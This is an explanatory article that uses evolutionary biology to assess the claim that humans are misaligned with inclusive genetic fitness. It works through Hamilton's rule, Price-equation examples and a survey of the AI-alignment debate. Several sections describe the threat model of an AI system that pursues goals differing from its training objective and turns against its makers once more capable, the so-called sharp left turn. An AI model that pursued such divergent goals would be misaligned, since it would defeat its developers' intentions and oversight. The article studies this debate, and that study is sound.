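# Are humans misaligned with inclusive genetic fitness?

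## What is inclusive genetic fitness, and who says humans are misaligned with it?

In evolutionary biology, inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) measures how much an individual does to pass on its genes. It counts the individual's own reproduction and its effects on the reproduction of relatives, with close relatives counting for more than distant ones. The British biologist William Hamilton introduced the idea in 1964, largely to explain why animals sometimes help their kin even when doing so reduces their own reproduction.

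Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since taken up the term. AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend, and several writers who think this problem is very hard cite humans as a precedent. They argue that natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, yet produced a species that uses contraception and cares about music and good food. Critics reply that humans are an odd example of failure, since there are eight billion of them and they dote on their children. Who is right depends partly on biology and demography, and partly on what "misaligned" can mean when natural selection has no intentions.

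### Natural selection and fitness

A gene can exist in several versions, called alleles. A person carries two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and passes one of them at random to each child. Geneticists define evolution as a change over generations in how common each allele is in a population. Chance, mutation and migration can all cause such a change. Natural selection is the part of the change that happens because an allele affects how many copies its carriers leave.

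Natural selection doesn't require anyone to choose anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out in *An Alien God* (2007) that no one decided rattlesnakes should have rattles. Alleles for better rattles probably spread because snakes with better rattles survived more often.

Absolute fitness is the number of surviving offspring, or gene copies, left to the next generation. Relative fitness is absolute fitness divided by the population average, and it determines whether an allele becomes more common. Suppose a population has 100 copies of allele A and 900 of allele B, and each A leaves 1.2 copies on average while each B leaves 1.0. The next generation has 120 copies of A and 900 of B, so A's share rises from 10 per cent to about 11.8 per cent. If both alleles left twice as many copies, the population would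 grow faster, but A's share would still be about 11.8 per cent. The share would also be the same if both left half as many copies and the population shrank. A's absolute fitness is different in each case (1.2, 2.4 and 0.6), but its relative fitness is always about 1.18. A population can therefore grow without any selection, if every allele grows at the same rate, and selection can be strong in a population that is dying out.

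### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

An allele can also become more common when someone else who carries it reproduces. Relatedness (r) is the probability, above the population average, that two individuals share an allele through common descent. It is one half for full siblings, one quarter for half-siblings and one eighth for cousins. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* puts an individual's relatedness to itself at 1 and to a randomly selected member of the population at 0.

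Relatedness is genetic similarity above the population average, which people often confuse with the total share of genes two individuals have in common. Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of a human's genes, which does not make a chimpanzee a closer relative than a sister. Genes that everybody has cannot become more common, so sharing them does not count towards relatedness. A sister is related by one half because, wherever people differ, she has an extra fifty-fifty chance of having inherited the same variant.

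Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between the two, b is the number of additional offspring the relative has because of the help, and c is the number of offspring the helper forgoes. Suppose a woman spends years helping her full sister raise a family, and as a result has one fewer child while her sister has three more. Full sisters have a relatedness of 0.5, so rb is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. This exceeds c, which is 1, so selection favours the help.

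Counting gene copies directly gives the same answer and shows why the rule works. Suppose the woman carries one copy of a rare allele that disposes people to help their sisters. The child she gave up would have inherited it with probability one half, so the allele loses half a copy on average. Her sister carries it with probability one half and, if she does, passes it to each child with probability one half. Her three additional children therefore carry 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 copies on average, for a net gain of a quarter of a copy. If the same help had gone to a half-sister, rb would have been 0.75 and the allele would have lost copies on average. A cousin would need more than eight additional children to make up for the one given up. Yudkowsky gives a similar example in *An Alien God*, where a gene leads its carrier to give up one unit of resources to provide three to a brother.

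Inclusive fitness turns this calculation into a score for an individual. Hamilton's definition, which Wild and West (2026) quote in full in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, starts with the number of adult offspring an individual produces. It then removes whatever is due to the individual's social environment and adds the benefits and harms the individual causes to its neighbours' offspring numbers, each multiplied by relatedness. The removal prevents the same child from being counted twice. In the case of the two sisters, the three additional children are added to the helper's score at half weight and removed from the mother's. A popular shortcut is to add up all of a person's nieces and nephews at half weight, but this gives the wrong total because most of those children would have existed anyway.

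Wild and West also write the definition as an equation:

W = w̄ + (β₀ + β₁r)Δz

Here W is the individual's inclusive fitness, w̄ is the average reproductive success in the population, and Δz is how far the individual's behaviour departs from the average. The coefficient β₀ is the effect of that departure on the individual's own reproduction, and β₁ is its effect on the reproduction of a social partner. For costly help, β₀ is a loss, −c, and β₁ is a gain, b, so the bracket becomes rb − c. Hamilton's rule is satisfied when the bracket is positive. For the helpful sister, it is 1.5 − 1, a net gain of half a child.

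Biologists split inclusive fitness into a direct part, which comes from an individual's own offspring, and an indirect part, which comes from the individual's effects on the offspring of relatives. Care for one's own children belongs to the direct part. Forum posts about AI often count it as indirect, perhaps because a daughter has the same r of one half as a sister, so feeding her looks like helping kin. But Hamilton counts *adult* offspring, so a parent who keeps a child alive to adulthood adds to the parent's own number. *Extensive fitness and human cooperation* likewise defines direct fitness as involving one's direct offspring and indirect fitness as coming from helping others who are genetically related. Parental love, which both sides of the dispute bring up, is therefore evidence about direct fitness, and evidence about indirect fitness has to come from what people do for siblings,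 nephews and cousins.

Biologists still argue about how far to rely on these concepts. In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the philosopher Birch (2017) tries to reconcile the camps. He grants the critics that the most general version of Hamilton's rule is close to a tautology. It restates a change in gene frequency in finer detail, much as a state-by-state tally restates who won a presidential election, so it predicts nothing by itself, though he still thinks it useful for sorting explanations. He also grants that a score for a single individual makes sense only if individuals' effects on one another's reproduction simply add up, and if each effect depends on the genes of the one who acts. Birch thinks these conditions rarely hold exactly, but hold approximately when selection is weak in a particular way. Wild and West, who defend the concept, also say it is only approximately true that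 selection leads organisms to look *as if* designed to maximize fitness. These refinements matter little to the argument about humans, because a couple who choose to have no children, and who do not spend the time saved on their relatives' families, score low on any version.

### How the premise entered the AI debate

The idea that humans failed to inherit the "goal" of evolution reached AI circles through three blog posts that Yudkowsky wrote in November 2007: *An Alien God* (2 November), *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (11 November) and *Thou Art Godshatter* (13 November). The dates come from GreaterWrong (2007), a mirror of the forum LessWrong. The posts are about natural selection and where human desires come from, not AI. *Adaptation-Executers* takes its title from a remark by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology.

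*Thou Art Godshatter* has the fullest version of the argument. Yudkowsky writes that no human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century. He asks why natural selection did not produce creatures that care only about fitness, which would have sex only to reproduce and would stop eating sweets as soon as sweets began to harm their prospects. His answer is that for millions of years animal brains could not foresee distant outcomes such as a child surviving the winter, so selection favoured brains that found nearby things such as fat, sugar and sex rewarding, because these tended to go together with reproduction. When brains capable of general planning evolved, they planned how to get the rewards that were already there. Replacing all those rewards with a single desire for fitness would have required rebuilding the whole motivational system at once, and selection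 can only accumulate small changes that are each useful on their own. He writes that one goal "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". In 2007 he thought this was good, because a species obsessed with its gene copies would be dull.

The same kind of mismatch is more worrying in an AI system, because the more capable the system is, the more damage it could do by pursuing a wrong goal. Developers train a modern AI system by scoring its outputs with a formula, called the training objective or loss function, and repeatedly adjusting the system's internal numbers to improve the score, usually by gradient descent. The formula is part of the training procedure, and the finished system need not contain a copy of it or tend to pursue it for its own sake. A system that pursues what the developers meant can earn the same score as one that pursues something that merely accompanied it during training,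 and the two can look identical until they meet conditions in which their goals lead to different behavior. Researchers use the term inner misalignment for cases where a trained or selected system pursues a goal other than the one it was selected by.

In June 2022 Yudkowsky used humans as his main evidence that AI systems will not pursue the objective they are trained on. His *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will end in catastrophe. In item 16 he writes, "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness". He argues that natural selection applied a simple, exact criterion for a very long time and still did not produce minds that pursue it, so training on an exact loss function cannot be expected to produce a system that pursues that function. He adds that this happened in the only case anyone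 has observed.

In item 15, Yudkowsky argues that human behaviour diverged from fitness late, when technology including contraception arrived far too quickly for selection to respond. The divergence did not begin with farming, which he places roughly 40,000 years into a 50,000-year expansion of modern humans. He expects AI systems likewise to seem well-behaved until their abilities jump. He also anticipates the objection that gradient descent differs from natural selection, for instance by having less of an information bottleneck, and replies that human evolution is the only example we have of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence. That is a fair description of the evidence, but the argument's chief weakness is that a single case cannot show which of its features would recur.

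Item 21 is meant to explain why a creature's abilities can keep working in new conditions while its goals stop matching the criterion it was selected or trained on. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which selection or training can correct. A goal that agreed with the criterion in all past conditions, but departs from it in new ones, produces no such failure. Yudkowsky writes that hominids' abilities therefore took them all the way to the Moon, while their goals no longer matched "relative inclusive reproductive fitness" very well. The word "relative" appears only in this item, though it greatly affects how humanity scores.

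Later writers in this debate often quote a passage from *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI. Soares describes apes that eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. They could not do these things for the sake of IGF, since they cannot reason about anything so abstract. Their human descendants can, but they did not start eating and mating based on calculations about fitness. Instead they invented condoms, and they would resist anyone who tried to take away the pleasure of a good meal and make them work out the IGF by hand. Soares calls the moment when an AI system's abilities begin to extend far beyond its training the "sharp left turn", and he expects the good behaviour seen before it to break down in the same way. His reason resembles Yudkowsky's item 21: many kinds of training lead systems to the same accurate ways of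 thinking, so different systems converge on competence, but no comparable pressure makes them converge on the goals their makers intended. He notes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not to replace their enjoyment of meals with a plan for maximizing IGF.

Soares's passage does not separate a claim about what people do (they use condoms) from a claim about what people want (they do not aim at fitness). Someone could accept the claim about wants and deny that behaviour has drifted far from what selection favours, and several critics do roughly that. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, lists the main contributions in his review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. Quintin Pope, Kaj Sotala and Jacob Cannell replied to the two 2022 texts in 2023, and Beren Millidge replied in 2024.

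### The case on each side

People who call humans misaligned point out that women in most rich countries now have fewer than the 2.1 or so children each needed to replace a generation, although the people having so few are seldom short of food or shelter. Contraception lets them have sex without reproducing. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a written dialogue with Cannell, a forum user called TekhneMakre adds that few men take much interest in donating sperm, although it would be an easy way to father children, and that he would feel revulsion at a humanity made up only of copies of himself. He compares what people do with what they could achieve, given the opportunities they already have, if they were trying to spread their genes. Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to the future in *A lot of people want kids*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.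 They write that whenever technology has offered people more of what they like, such as sex without reproduction, humanity has accepted, and they expect that people would one day trade away their genomes too for longer and healthier lives. On this view, wanting children is different from wanting fitness, and hardly anybody wants fitness.

Cannell considers humans a great success by the number of copies of their genes. He estimates that if a typical great ape species scores 1, humanity scores more than 10,000. He regards the childlessness of particular people as irrelevant, because only a small fraction of individuals reproduce in many species, and selection works by trying many variants, most of which fail. People love their children and work hard to raise them, and the desires for sex, food and status still lead most people to have a family. Some men have committed crimes to father more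 children through sperm donation. Cannell also argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that if intelligence commonly stopped serving reproduction, we should find remains of intelligent species that died out, and nobody has. This last argument is weak, because there would also be no such remains if no earlier species had become that intelligent. The number of gene copies is harder to dismiss, but it measures absolute fitness. Average relative fitness is 1 in a population of any size, so population growth can't rebut Yudkowsky's item 21 as he worded it.

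## What could "misaligned" mean when natural selection has no intentions?

An employee can be misaligned with an employer because both have aims that can be compared. Natural selection has no aims, so anyone who calls humans misaligned with it has to judge them against some other standard. Writers in this dispute have used at least four standards, often without saying which, and the choice frequently determines whether they conclude that humans are misaligned.

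### Four standards

The species standard measures alignment by the total number of copies of human genes in the world. Cannell relies on it when he cites the size of the human population. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* he argues that a population can be perfectly aligned even when nearly every individual in it is almost completely misaligned.

TekhneMakre's attainable standard compares how far a person spreads their genes with how far they could have. A father of twelve can still fall short, because he could also have donated sperm. Cannell objects that the reason for a shortfall makes no difference, since a person who dies young and a person who decides against children both leave no copies. TekhneMakre answers that the reason is evidence of what the person was trying to do. Much of this disagreement is about what a person "could" have done. A healthy man who never wanted children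 could have had descendants, while a boy who died of measles could not. The attainable standard therefore already involves a judgement about choice, unlike a plain count of gene copies.

The species standard and the attainable standard are both outcome standards, under which only the resulting gene copies matter, whatever anyone wants. The motivation standard, which Yudkowsky used in item 16 of *AGI Ruin* and Soares used in his passage about the apes, depends on whether people want fitness itself. A woman with ten children fails it if she had them because she likes children. Cannell replies that a brain running on about 20 watts could never calculate how each act would affect its owner's gene copies. He argues that a brain will do better by pursuing proxies, which are things people are motivated to pursue that tended to raise fitness in ancestral conditions, such as sex, sweetness or status.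 Cannell is probably right that this is the better way to build an animal, but his argument only explains why people fail the motivation standard.

Under what could be called the robustness standard, people are misaligned if their behaviour would stop tracking fitness when their options changed. TekhneMakre eventually settles on something close to this, describing a creature that pursues a goal resembling fitness in the conditions where selection took place, and pursues it at the expense of fitness elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares also use this standard when they predict that people would one day trade away their genomes. Counting births can't show whether people meet the standard, because it concerns what they would do in circumstances that may never arise. The nearest thing to a test is a past change in people's options, such as the arrival of reliable contraception.

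### Four people, judged by each standard

The table applies the standards to four imaginary people. The numbers follow Hamilton's rule, so a person's own child counts as 1 and an additional child of a full sister counts as one half.

| Person | Species: total gene copies | Attainable: own genes against what was possible | Motivation: wants fitness itself? | Robustness: would still track fitness with other options? |
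|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sperm donor with hundreds of offspring | Little change, if the mothers would otherwise have used another donor | Hundreds, close to the most a man can reach | Only if he donates in order to spread his genes | Yes if he wants to spread his genes; no if he wants the fee |
| Parent of two | Roughly replaces the two parents | 2, usually fewer than were possible | Almost certainly not | Uncertain; depends on what the parent values in having children |
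| Childless aunt who raises her sister's daughters | Rises only by nieces who would otherwise not have been born or survived | One half for each such niece | Almost certainly not | Doubtful, if she would care as much for an adopted niece |
| Adoptive parent of an unrelated child | Rises only if the child would otherwise have died or later had fewer children | 0 from this child, and a loss if the adoption replaces a birth | No | No; the care already goes to a child who is not kin |

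Cannell's standard would favour an adoptive parent who saves a child from dying over a sperm donor, and TekhneMakre's would favour the donor. A donor at a clinic may add nobody to the population, because the same women would have had children by another man, but he passes on many copies of his own alleles. The adoptive parent adds one person to the species but does not spread their own alleles.

The relative fitness of the parent of two depends on how many surviving children others have. If the population average is 2.4, the parent's relative fitness is 2 ÷ 2.4, or about 0.83, and alleles typical of such parents become rarer. If the average is 1.5, the parent's relative fitness is about 1.33 and those alleles become more common. In both cases, the parent falls equally short of the number of children they could have had.

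To match the parent of two, the aunt needs four additional nieces, since 4 × 0.5 = 2. An aunt who makes four nieces' childhoods much happier, in a country where nearly all children survive, may add nothing to her inclusive fitness, because only additional nieces count.

The motivation column has almost no connection with the numbers. TekhneMakre counts the most prolific sperm donors, and women who freely choose to have a dozen children, among the very few people who seem to be pursuing inclusive fitness. Even for them, the number of children is weak evidence of the motive. A man might father hundreds of children because he enjoys being important, and he might stop if offered a better way to feel important.

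### Functions without a designer

Biologists often say what a trait is for, such as that the heart is for pumping blood, without meaning that anybody planned it. If this way of talking is legitimate, it might give "misaligned" a meaning that doesn't require natural selection to have a mind.

The best-known way to make sense of misalignment without intentions is the selected-effect account, which the philosophers Ruth Millikan (in 1984) and Karen Neander (in 1991) developed. It defines a trait's function as the effect that explains, through past natural selection, why the trait exists. Hearts are common because ancestors whose hearts pumped blood left more descendants, so pumping is the heart's function. Noses support glasses, but they did not spread for that reason, so that use is accidental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February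 2026) lists the ability to distinguish functions from accidents, and from malfunctions, among the things philosophers usually want from a theory of function. On the selected-effect account, a heart that can't pump is defective because pumping is still the effect for which selection favoured hearts. Traits can therefore fail to do what they are, in a sense, supposed to do, even though nobody intended them to do it.

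The selected-effects account supports the claim that humans are misaligned less than it first seems to. When a couple enjoy sex and use a condom, their sexual desire doesn't fulfil its function, since it presumably spread because it led to offspring. But the desire isn't malfunctioning. Healthy lungs fail to take in oxygen under water because of their surroundings, and the couple's desire likewise works as it did in their ancestors, but in conditions where it no longer leads to children. Selected-effect functions also belong to traits that recur over generations, such as hearts and desires. A whole person is not a trait that selection favoured for some effect, so the account doesn't imply that a childless person is malfunctioning.

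One difficulty for selected-effect accounts is that functions change. Feathers may have spread first as mating displays, then helped with body temperature, and then served for flight. Critics ask at what point a trait gains or loses a function. One answer, Peter Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory, counts only recent selection. On this view, a human desire that stopped raising fitness for long enough would eventually lose its function, so it could no longer be failing to perform it.

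Selection doesn't always favour a trait consistently. Under frequency-dependent selection, for example, a trait can be helpful when rare and harmful when common. Christie and colleagues argued in 2022 that such cases are so widespread that the simple selected-effect account covers only the less interesting ones. The philosopher Samir Okasha replied that the problem may be less severe if the population usually settles into a stable equilibrium. Justin Garson, another philosopher, replied that we often need to mention a trait's recent or partial contribution to fitness, even if its full history is more complicated.

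Robert Cummins's rival account, from 1975, defines a part's function without reference to its history, as what the part contributes to some capacity of the larger system. Pistons, for example, contribute to a car's capacity to carry people. A heart with a hole in it lacks the function of circulating blood adequately, and Cummins explicitly rejects the demand for an account of malfunction. Philosophers who follow him can describe what sexual desire does in a modern couple, but their account gives no standard by which the desire could be misaligned. Biologists seem to need both notions for different purposes, as several pluralists have argued, so the selected-effect reading of "supposed to" is permissible but not required.

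### Organisms that act as if they had a goal

Another body of theory concerns whole organisms. The biologist Alan Grafen has led a project called formal Darwinism, which aims to show mathematically when natural selection produces organisms that behave as if they were maximising fitness. One side of it is the Price equation, which in its simplest form is:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the value of some trait, z̄ is its population average, w is the number of offspring an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. If offspring resemble their parents on average, the equation gives the change in z̄ from one generation to the next. It describes a population and has no term for anyone's goal.

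The other side is an optimisation program, which states mathematically the options open to an agent and the quantity the agent maximises by choosing among them. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* explains that earlier papers in the project linked the two sides under explicit assumptions about genetics. The paper itself does not make that link, partly in the hope that a more direct argument can do without those assumptions.

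Biologists who study behaviour use the result as a working rule. According to *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, organisms at equilibrium should look like rational actors who choose whichever available option maximises inclusive fitness. Researchers can then predict how many eggs a bird should lay, or how much food a cub should leave for its sibling, without knowing which genes are involved.

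The rule's defenders admit that it has limits. If two hunters together catch more than twice what one catches alone, their effects don't simply add up, so there is no obvious way to say how much of the surplus each one caused, and inclusive fitness becomes hard to define. Birch doubts the more general claim that selection reliably makes organisms behave as if they were close to maximising inclusive fitness. How far it does so depends on how stable the environment is, how much chance affects gene frequencies, and how genes produce the trait. Most people's environment has changed enormously in a few generations, so the theory now gives no strong reason to expect them to behave as if they were maximising inclusive fitness.

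"Maximising" also has a narrower meaning here than in the forum debate. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* recommends thinking of it as a contest between a rare mutant and the common type. The common type is stable when no rare alternative would spread faster against it. This is a weaker requirement than having as many descendants as one's circumstances allow, so TekhneMakre's attainable standard for humans is stricter than what the biologists' theory predicts for any species. A bird that could nest in a hundred unguarded boxes but has no inclination to do so could meet the biologists' standard and fail TekhneMakre's.

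Okasha examined this way of talking in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to the University of Bristol's page on the book, agential thinking treats an organism as an agent pursuing a goal, such as survival or reproduction, and its traits as strategies for reaching that goal. Okasha argues that this works only where there is unity of purpose, meaning that the organism's parts contribute to one overall goal. Individual organisms usually meet that condition because most of the genes in a body spread in the same way. Genes and groups meet it less often.

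Biologists and philosophers disagree about how seriously to take such talk. Gardner (2019) complained that Okasha concentrated on whether agency describes organisms well, when scientists would do better to ask whether thinking in terms of agents leads to testable hypotheses. Godfrey-Smith had earlier accused biologists who think this way of "Darwinian paranoia". *Agential thinking* reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's reply that Godfrey-Smith gave neither good examples nor an extended argument for the charge, but still calls for more discussion of the dangers. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, argue that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest hypotheses, but can also leave things out.

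The most useful distinction for the question about humans is between selection and the organisms it produces. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* points out that natural selection works by changing gene frequencies, while purposeful traits appear only in whole organisms and, occasionally, in tightly integrated groups. A biologist can say that a bird has the goal of reproducing without saying that natural selection has a goal or that the bird wants to reproduce. Even an oak, which has no motives, can look as if it were maximising its inclusive fitness. Evidence of as-if maximising can therefore bear on the outcome standards, but it can't show that a person passes the motivation standard.

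### Is fitness the target of selection or a measure of it?

Kaj Sotala, one of the critics who replied to Yudkowsky and Soares in 2023, rejects the premise that evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness. He argues that selection favours particular traits, and that fitness is a measure of how strongly it favours them.

His main example is a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. For simplicity, one gene determines the colour, with a light allele at a frequency of 60 per cent and a dark allele at 40 per cent. Of 100 moths, 36 have two light alleles, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark alleles. The breeder lets all the moths with two light alleles reproduce, three quarters of the mixed ones, and half of those with two dark alleles. That leaves 36, 36 and 8 moths. Each contributes 100 gametes (eggs or sperm), and each gamete carries one allele.

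The 36 moths with two light alleles contribute 3,600 light alleles. The 36 mixed moths contribute 1,800 of each kind, and the 8 moths with two dark alleles contribute 800 dark ones. The next generation starts with 5,400 light alleles and 2,600 dark. The original population had 120 light alleles and 80 dark, so each light allele left 45 copies on average and each dark allele left 32.5. These averages are the fitnesses of the two alleles. The light allele's share has risen from 60 to 67.5 per cent.

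The Price equation gives the same result. Let z be 1 for a light allele and 0 for a dark one. The average fitness is 8,000 ÷ 200 = 40, and the covariance between fitness and lightness is 0.6 × 45 − 0.6 × 40 = 3. Dividing 3 by 40 gives 0.075, which is the rise in the light allele's frequency from 0.6 to 0.675.

Sotala thinks it would be odd to say that the breeder optimised the moths for fitness. The breeder wanted light moths, and the figures 45 and 32.5 only measure how much the breeder's choices favoured one allele over the other. If the breeder had preferred dark moths, the dark allele would have had the higher fitness. Whatever anyone selects for has the highest fitness by definition. He then replaces the breeder with birds that eat the moths they can see most easily, and the arithmetic stays the same.

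Natural selection also changes direction. Peppered moths in England were mostly light until factory soot darkened the cities, when dark moths became better hidden and more common. When the air became cleaner, light moths took over again. Some bacteria make a toxin and its antidote. Once all their surviving neighbours are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection favours bacteria that stop making it, and later those that stop making the antidote too. Then the toxin becomes useful again. Selection can even lower average fitness. Bushes that evolve trunks can shade and replace their neighbours, but a population of trees shading one another may produce less fruit than the bushes did. Sotala concludes that there was never one constant thing for humans to be optimised for. Selection favoured many specific desires, including a desire to look after children, and people still have them.

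A forum user called leogao accepts most of these facts, and agrees that calling fitness the objective is "somewhat sloppy shorthand", but thinks the breeder and the birds differ in an important way. The breeder could have picked a colour at random and then arranged the moths' lives so that this colour had the higher fitness. With the birds, chance may determine the surroundings, but the surroundings then determine which colour helps a moth survive and reproduce. In leogao's view, survival and reproduction are therefore closer to what selection targets than lightness or darkness is.

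The peppered moth example supports leogao's argument. Someone who knew that selection favoured whatever left more surviving offspring could have predicted both reversals, while someone who knew only that it favoured light moths would have made the wrong prediction when the soot arrived. Another participant in the same exchange makes a similar point about fur. In a changing climate, selection may favour long fur and then short fur, but it always favours the rule of growing long fur in the cold and short fur in the warm. A complete list of such rules for every environment would amount to fitness itself.

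However, that participant also helps Sotala's case by adding that selection can't distinguish between two dispositions that have the same effects in every situation that arises. Wherever a desire for fitness and a set of desires for food, sex and children led to the same behaviour, selection would have favoured them equally, except that the one that was simpler or took fewer resources would tend to win. Selection had no further way to favour a desire for fitness as such. So leogao is right about what determined which alleles spread, and Sotala is right that this criterion never had to appear in anyone's mind. Humans could still fail the motivation standard if both are right, but Sotala wouldn't call that a failure, since he thinks people should be compared with the desires selection favoured.

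### What survives of the word

TekhneMakre began the dialogue with Cannell by defending the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution, but by the end had dropped that wording because evolution has no utility function. A utility function ranks outcomes by how much an agent prefers them, and TekhneMakre uses the term for goals about the long-run future that an agent plans towards. Evolution doesn't plan or rank possible futures. TekhneMakre compares it to a computer program that searches for chip layouts with short delays. The program reliably finds layouts far better than random ones, but it has no preferences about the rest of the world.

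Cannell disagrees. He says that evolution consistently pushes populations towards fitter replicators, and that this direction is its utility function. As evidence, he suggests that someone could use a model that predicts fitness from DNA to compress the record of all the DNA that has ever existed, which would be impossible if the sequences were random. TekhneMakre accepts that evolution optimises in this sense, but not that a consistent direction is enough for a utility function. It is also not enough for "misaligned" in the ordinary sense, which suggests that somebody's goals have been thwarted.

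TekhneMakre therefore distinguishes two kinds of misalignment. An agent is values-misaligned with the agent that made it if it tramples its maker's goals. Humans can't be values-misaligned with evolution, because evolution is not an agent. An agent is selection-misaligned if the powerful process that produced it selected for one thing and the agent pursues something else. TekhneMakre thinks humans are selection-misaligned with the selection that took place in their own lineage. Selection-misalignment is close to what AI researchers call inner misalignment, and it requires only that the process had a criterion, which leogao's argument provides.

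Even though natural selection has no intentions, "misaligned" can still describe a factual difference between what selection favoured and what people pursue, without suggesting that people have done anything wrong. The motivation and robustness standards remain almost unchanged, since both can be stated without attributing wishes to evolution. The attainable standard also still works, as a measure of how far behaviour has moved from what the criterion would favour. The species standard is weakened the most, because a large population would be a success for evolution only if evolution aimed to produce many humans, and it has no aims.

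## Does the growth of the human population show that evolution succeeded?

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell argues that human brains have reshaped the world for about 10,000 years in pursuit of what people want, which is only a proxy for fitness. If those wants had been badly out of line with fitness, he reasons, there should now be few humans. There are billions, so he concludes that any misalignment had only small effects. This argument doesn't require evolution to have aims.

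### Eight billion people and a few hundred thousand apes

Estimates of ancient populations are rough, but perhaps five million people were alive when farming began about 12,000 years ago. The world population reached one billion around 1800 and 2.5 billion in 1950. The Kazakh news report *Әлем қартайып бара ма?* (BAQ.KZ) cites an estimate of 8.2 billion for 2026 from the Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation. If a generation lasts 30 years, the population grew by only about 1.4 per cent per generation between the start of farming and 1800, which means an average couple had about 2.03 children who survived to become parents. Since 1800 the population has grown by about a third per generation.

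Cannell estimates in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humanity outscores a typical great ape species by more than 10,000 to 1, but he gives no population figures. With 8.2 billion humans, he is right if a typical great ape species has fewer than 820,000 members. Conservationists' estimates are uncertain, but none of the other living great apes (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans) seems to number more than a few hundred thousand per species. Humans outnumber a species of 300,000 by about 27,000 to 1 and a species of 100,000 by 82,000 to 1.

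Part of this gap exists because people have hunted the other apes and cleared their forests. If a typical species would have had two million members without human interference, humanity's score would be about 4,100. That is a little below Cannell's figure but still very large, so his estimate is close enough for his purpose.

One commenter on Cannell's essay prefers to measure success by a species' total body mass. By that measure only cattle do better than humans, and they do so because people breed them for food. We can therefore infer almost nothing from their numbers about whether cattle want what selection favoured in their wild ancestors. A large human population is likewise compatible with many accounts of what humans want, so it is hard to infer alignment from population size.

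### What Cannell counts as failure

Cannell sets a low bar for success because he has in mind a scenario some people expect, in which a misaligned AI system causes human extinction, an outcome worth zero to the people who built it. The evolutionary counterpart would be a species whose intelligence led it to die out. In the comments on his essay, he says that even a population of a few million would be a partial success. He compares this with wealth. The most anybody could conceivably own might be $100 trillion, but nobody would say that a person with $100 billion had failed to get rich.

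Humans clearly pass this test so far. Another participant, who is more worried about AI than Cannell, agrees that humans do better than "catastrophically fail" but thinks the test isn't finished. The test also doesn't address Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about motives, since a species could pass it even if none of its members wanted fitness for its own sake.

Cannell also cites the lack of ruins from intelligent species that stopped reproducing. This is weak evidence if no earlier species was intelligent enough to leave ruins. In the comments he concedes that intelligent species may be very rare, or may usually move beyond biology so quickly that a planet produces only one. He thinks the truth is probably a combination of the two.

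Humanity's own survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody can find themselves in a lineage that has already died out. Suppose that nine in ten intelligent species stop reproducing and disappear. Members of the surviving species would look back on an unbroken line of ancestors who had children, but so would the survivors if only one in ten species disappeared. We therefore can't infer from our own unbroken line which of these worlds we live in. Cannell acknowledges this effect, which is why he relies on the lack of other species' ruins.

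The evidence is weaker still because a large species would take a long time to die out from low birth rates. If every woman had 1.5 children, rather than the 2.1 needed to replace a generation, each generation would be about 71 per cent as large as the one before. Starting from 8.2 billion, there would still be about 280 million people after ten generations, or three centuries, and it would take some 68 generations, or about 2,000 years, to reach the last person. People living in the early centuries of such a decline could see a huge population and conclude that the species was doing well.

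Cannell might answer that the test began long ago. He notes that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old and that many ancient peoples knew of contraceptive herbs. The population grew anyway, but older methods were much less reliable than the pill, so ancient people did not have the same choice that people have today.

### An allele can spread while its species dies out

TekhneMakre's main objection is that selection acts on relative fitness, so an allele can increase its share of the population while making the whole population smaller. He describes an allele whose carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but each copy makes everyone, including carriers, reproduce slightly less. For example, its carriers might grab food in a way that damages the common supply. The allele spreads until everybody has it, even if the species then dies out. An allele with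 the opposite effects disappears, even though it helps everyone reproduce.

For example, suppose a species reproduces asexually, so that offspring are copies of their parent. If no one carried the harmful allele, each individual would leave 1.2 offspring. Carriers leave 1.05 times as many offspring as non-carriers, but the allele also multiplies everyone's number of offspring by 1 − 0.3p, where p is the carriers' share of the population. At the start, p is 1 per cent.

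| Generation | Carriers' share | Offspring per carrier | Offspring per non-carrier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.26 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 94 | 50% | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 106 | 64% | 1.02 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 188 | 99% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The damage multiplies carriers' and non-carriers' offspring numbers by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ratio of carriers to non-carriers, which grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. For carriers to go from 1 per cent to 99 per cent of the population, that ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. This takes ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.05, or about 188 generations. Once everyone carries the allele, each individual leaves 1.2 × 0.7 × 1.05 offspring, or about 0.88. The population then shrinks by about 12 per cent each generation, and nothing in the example stops it from reaching zero.

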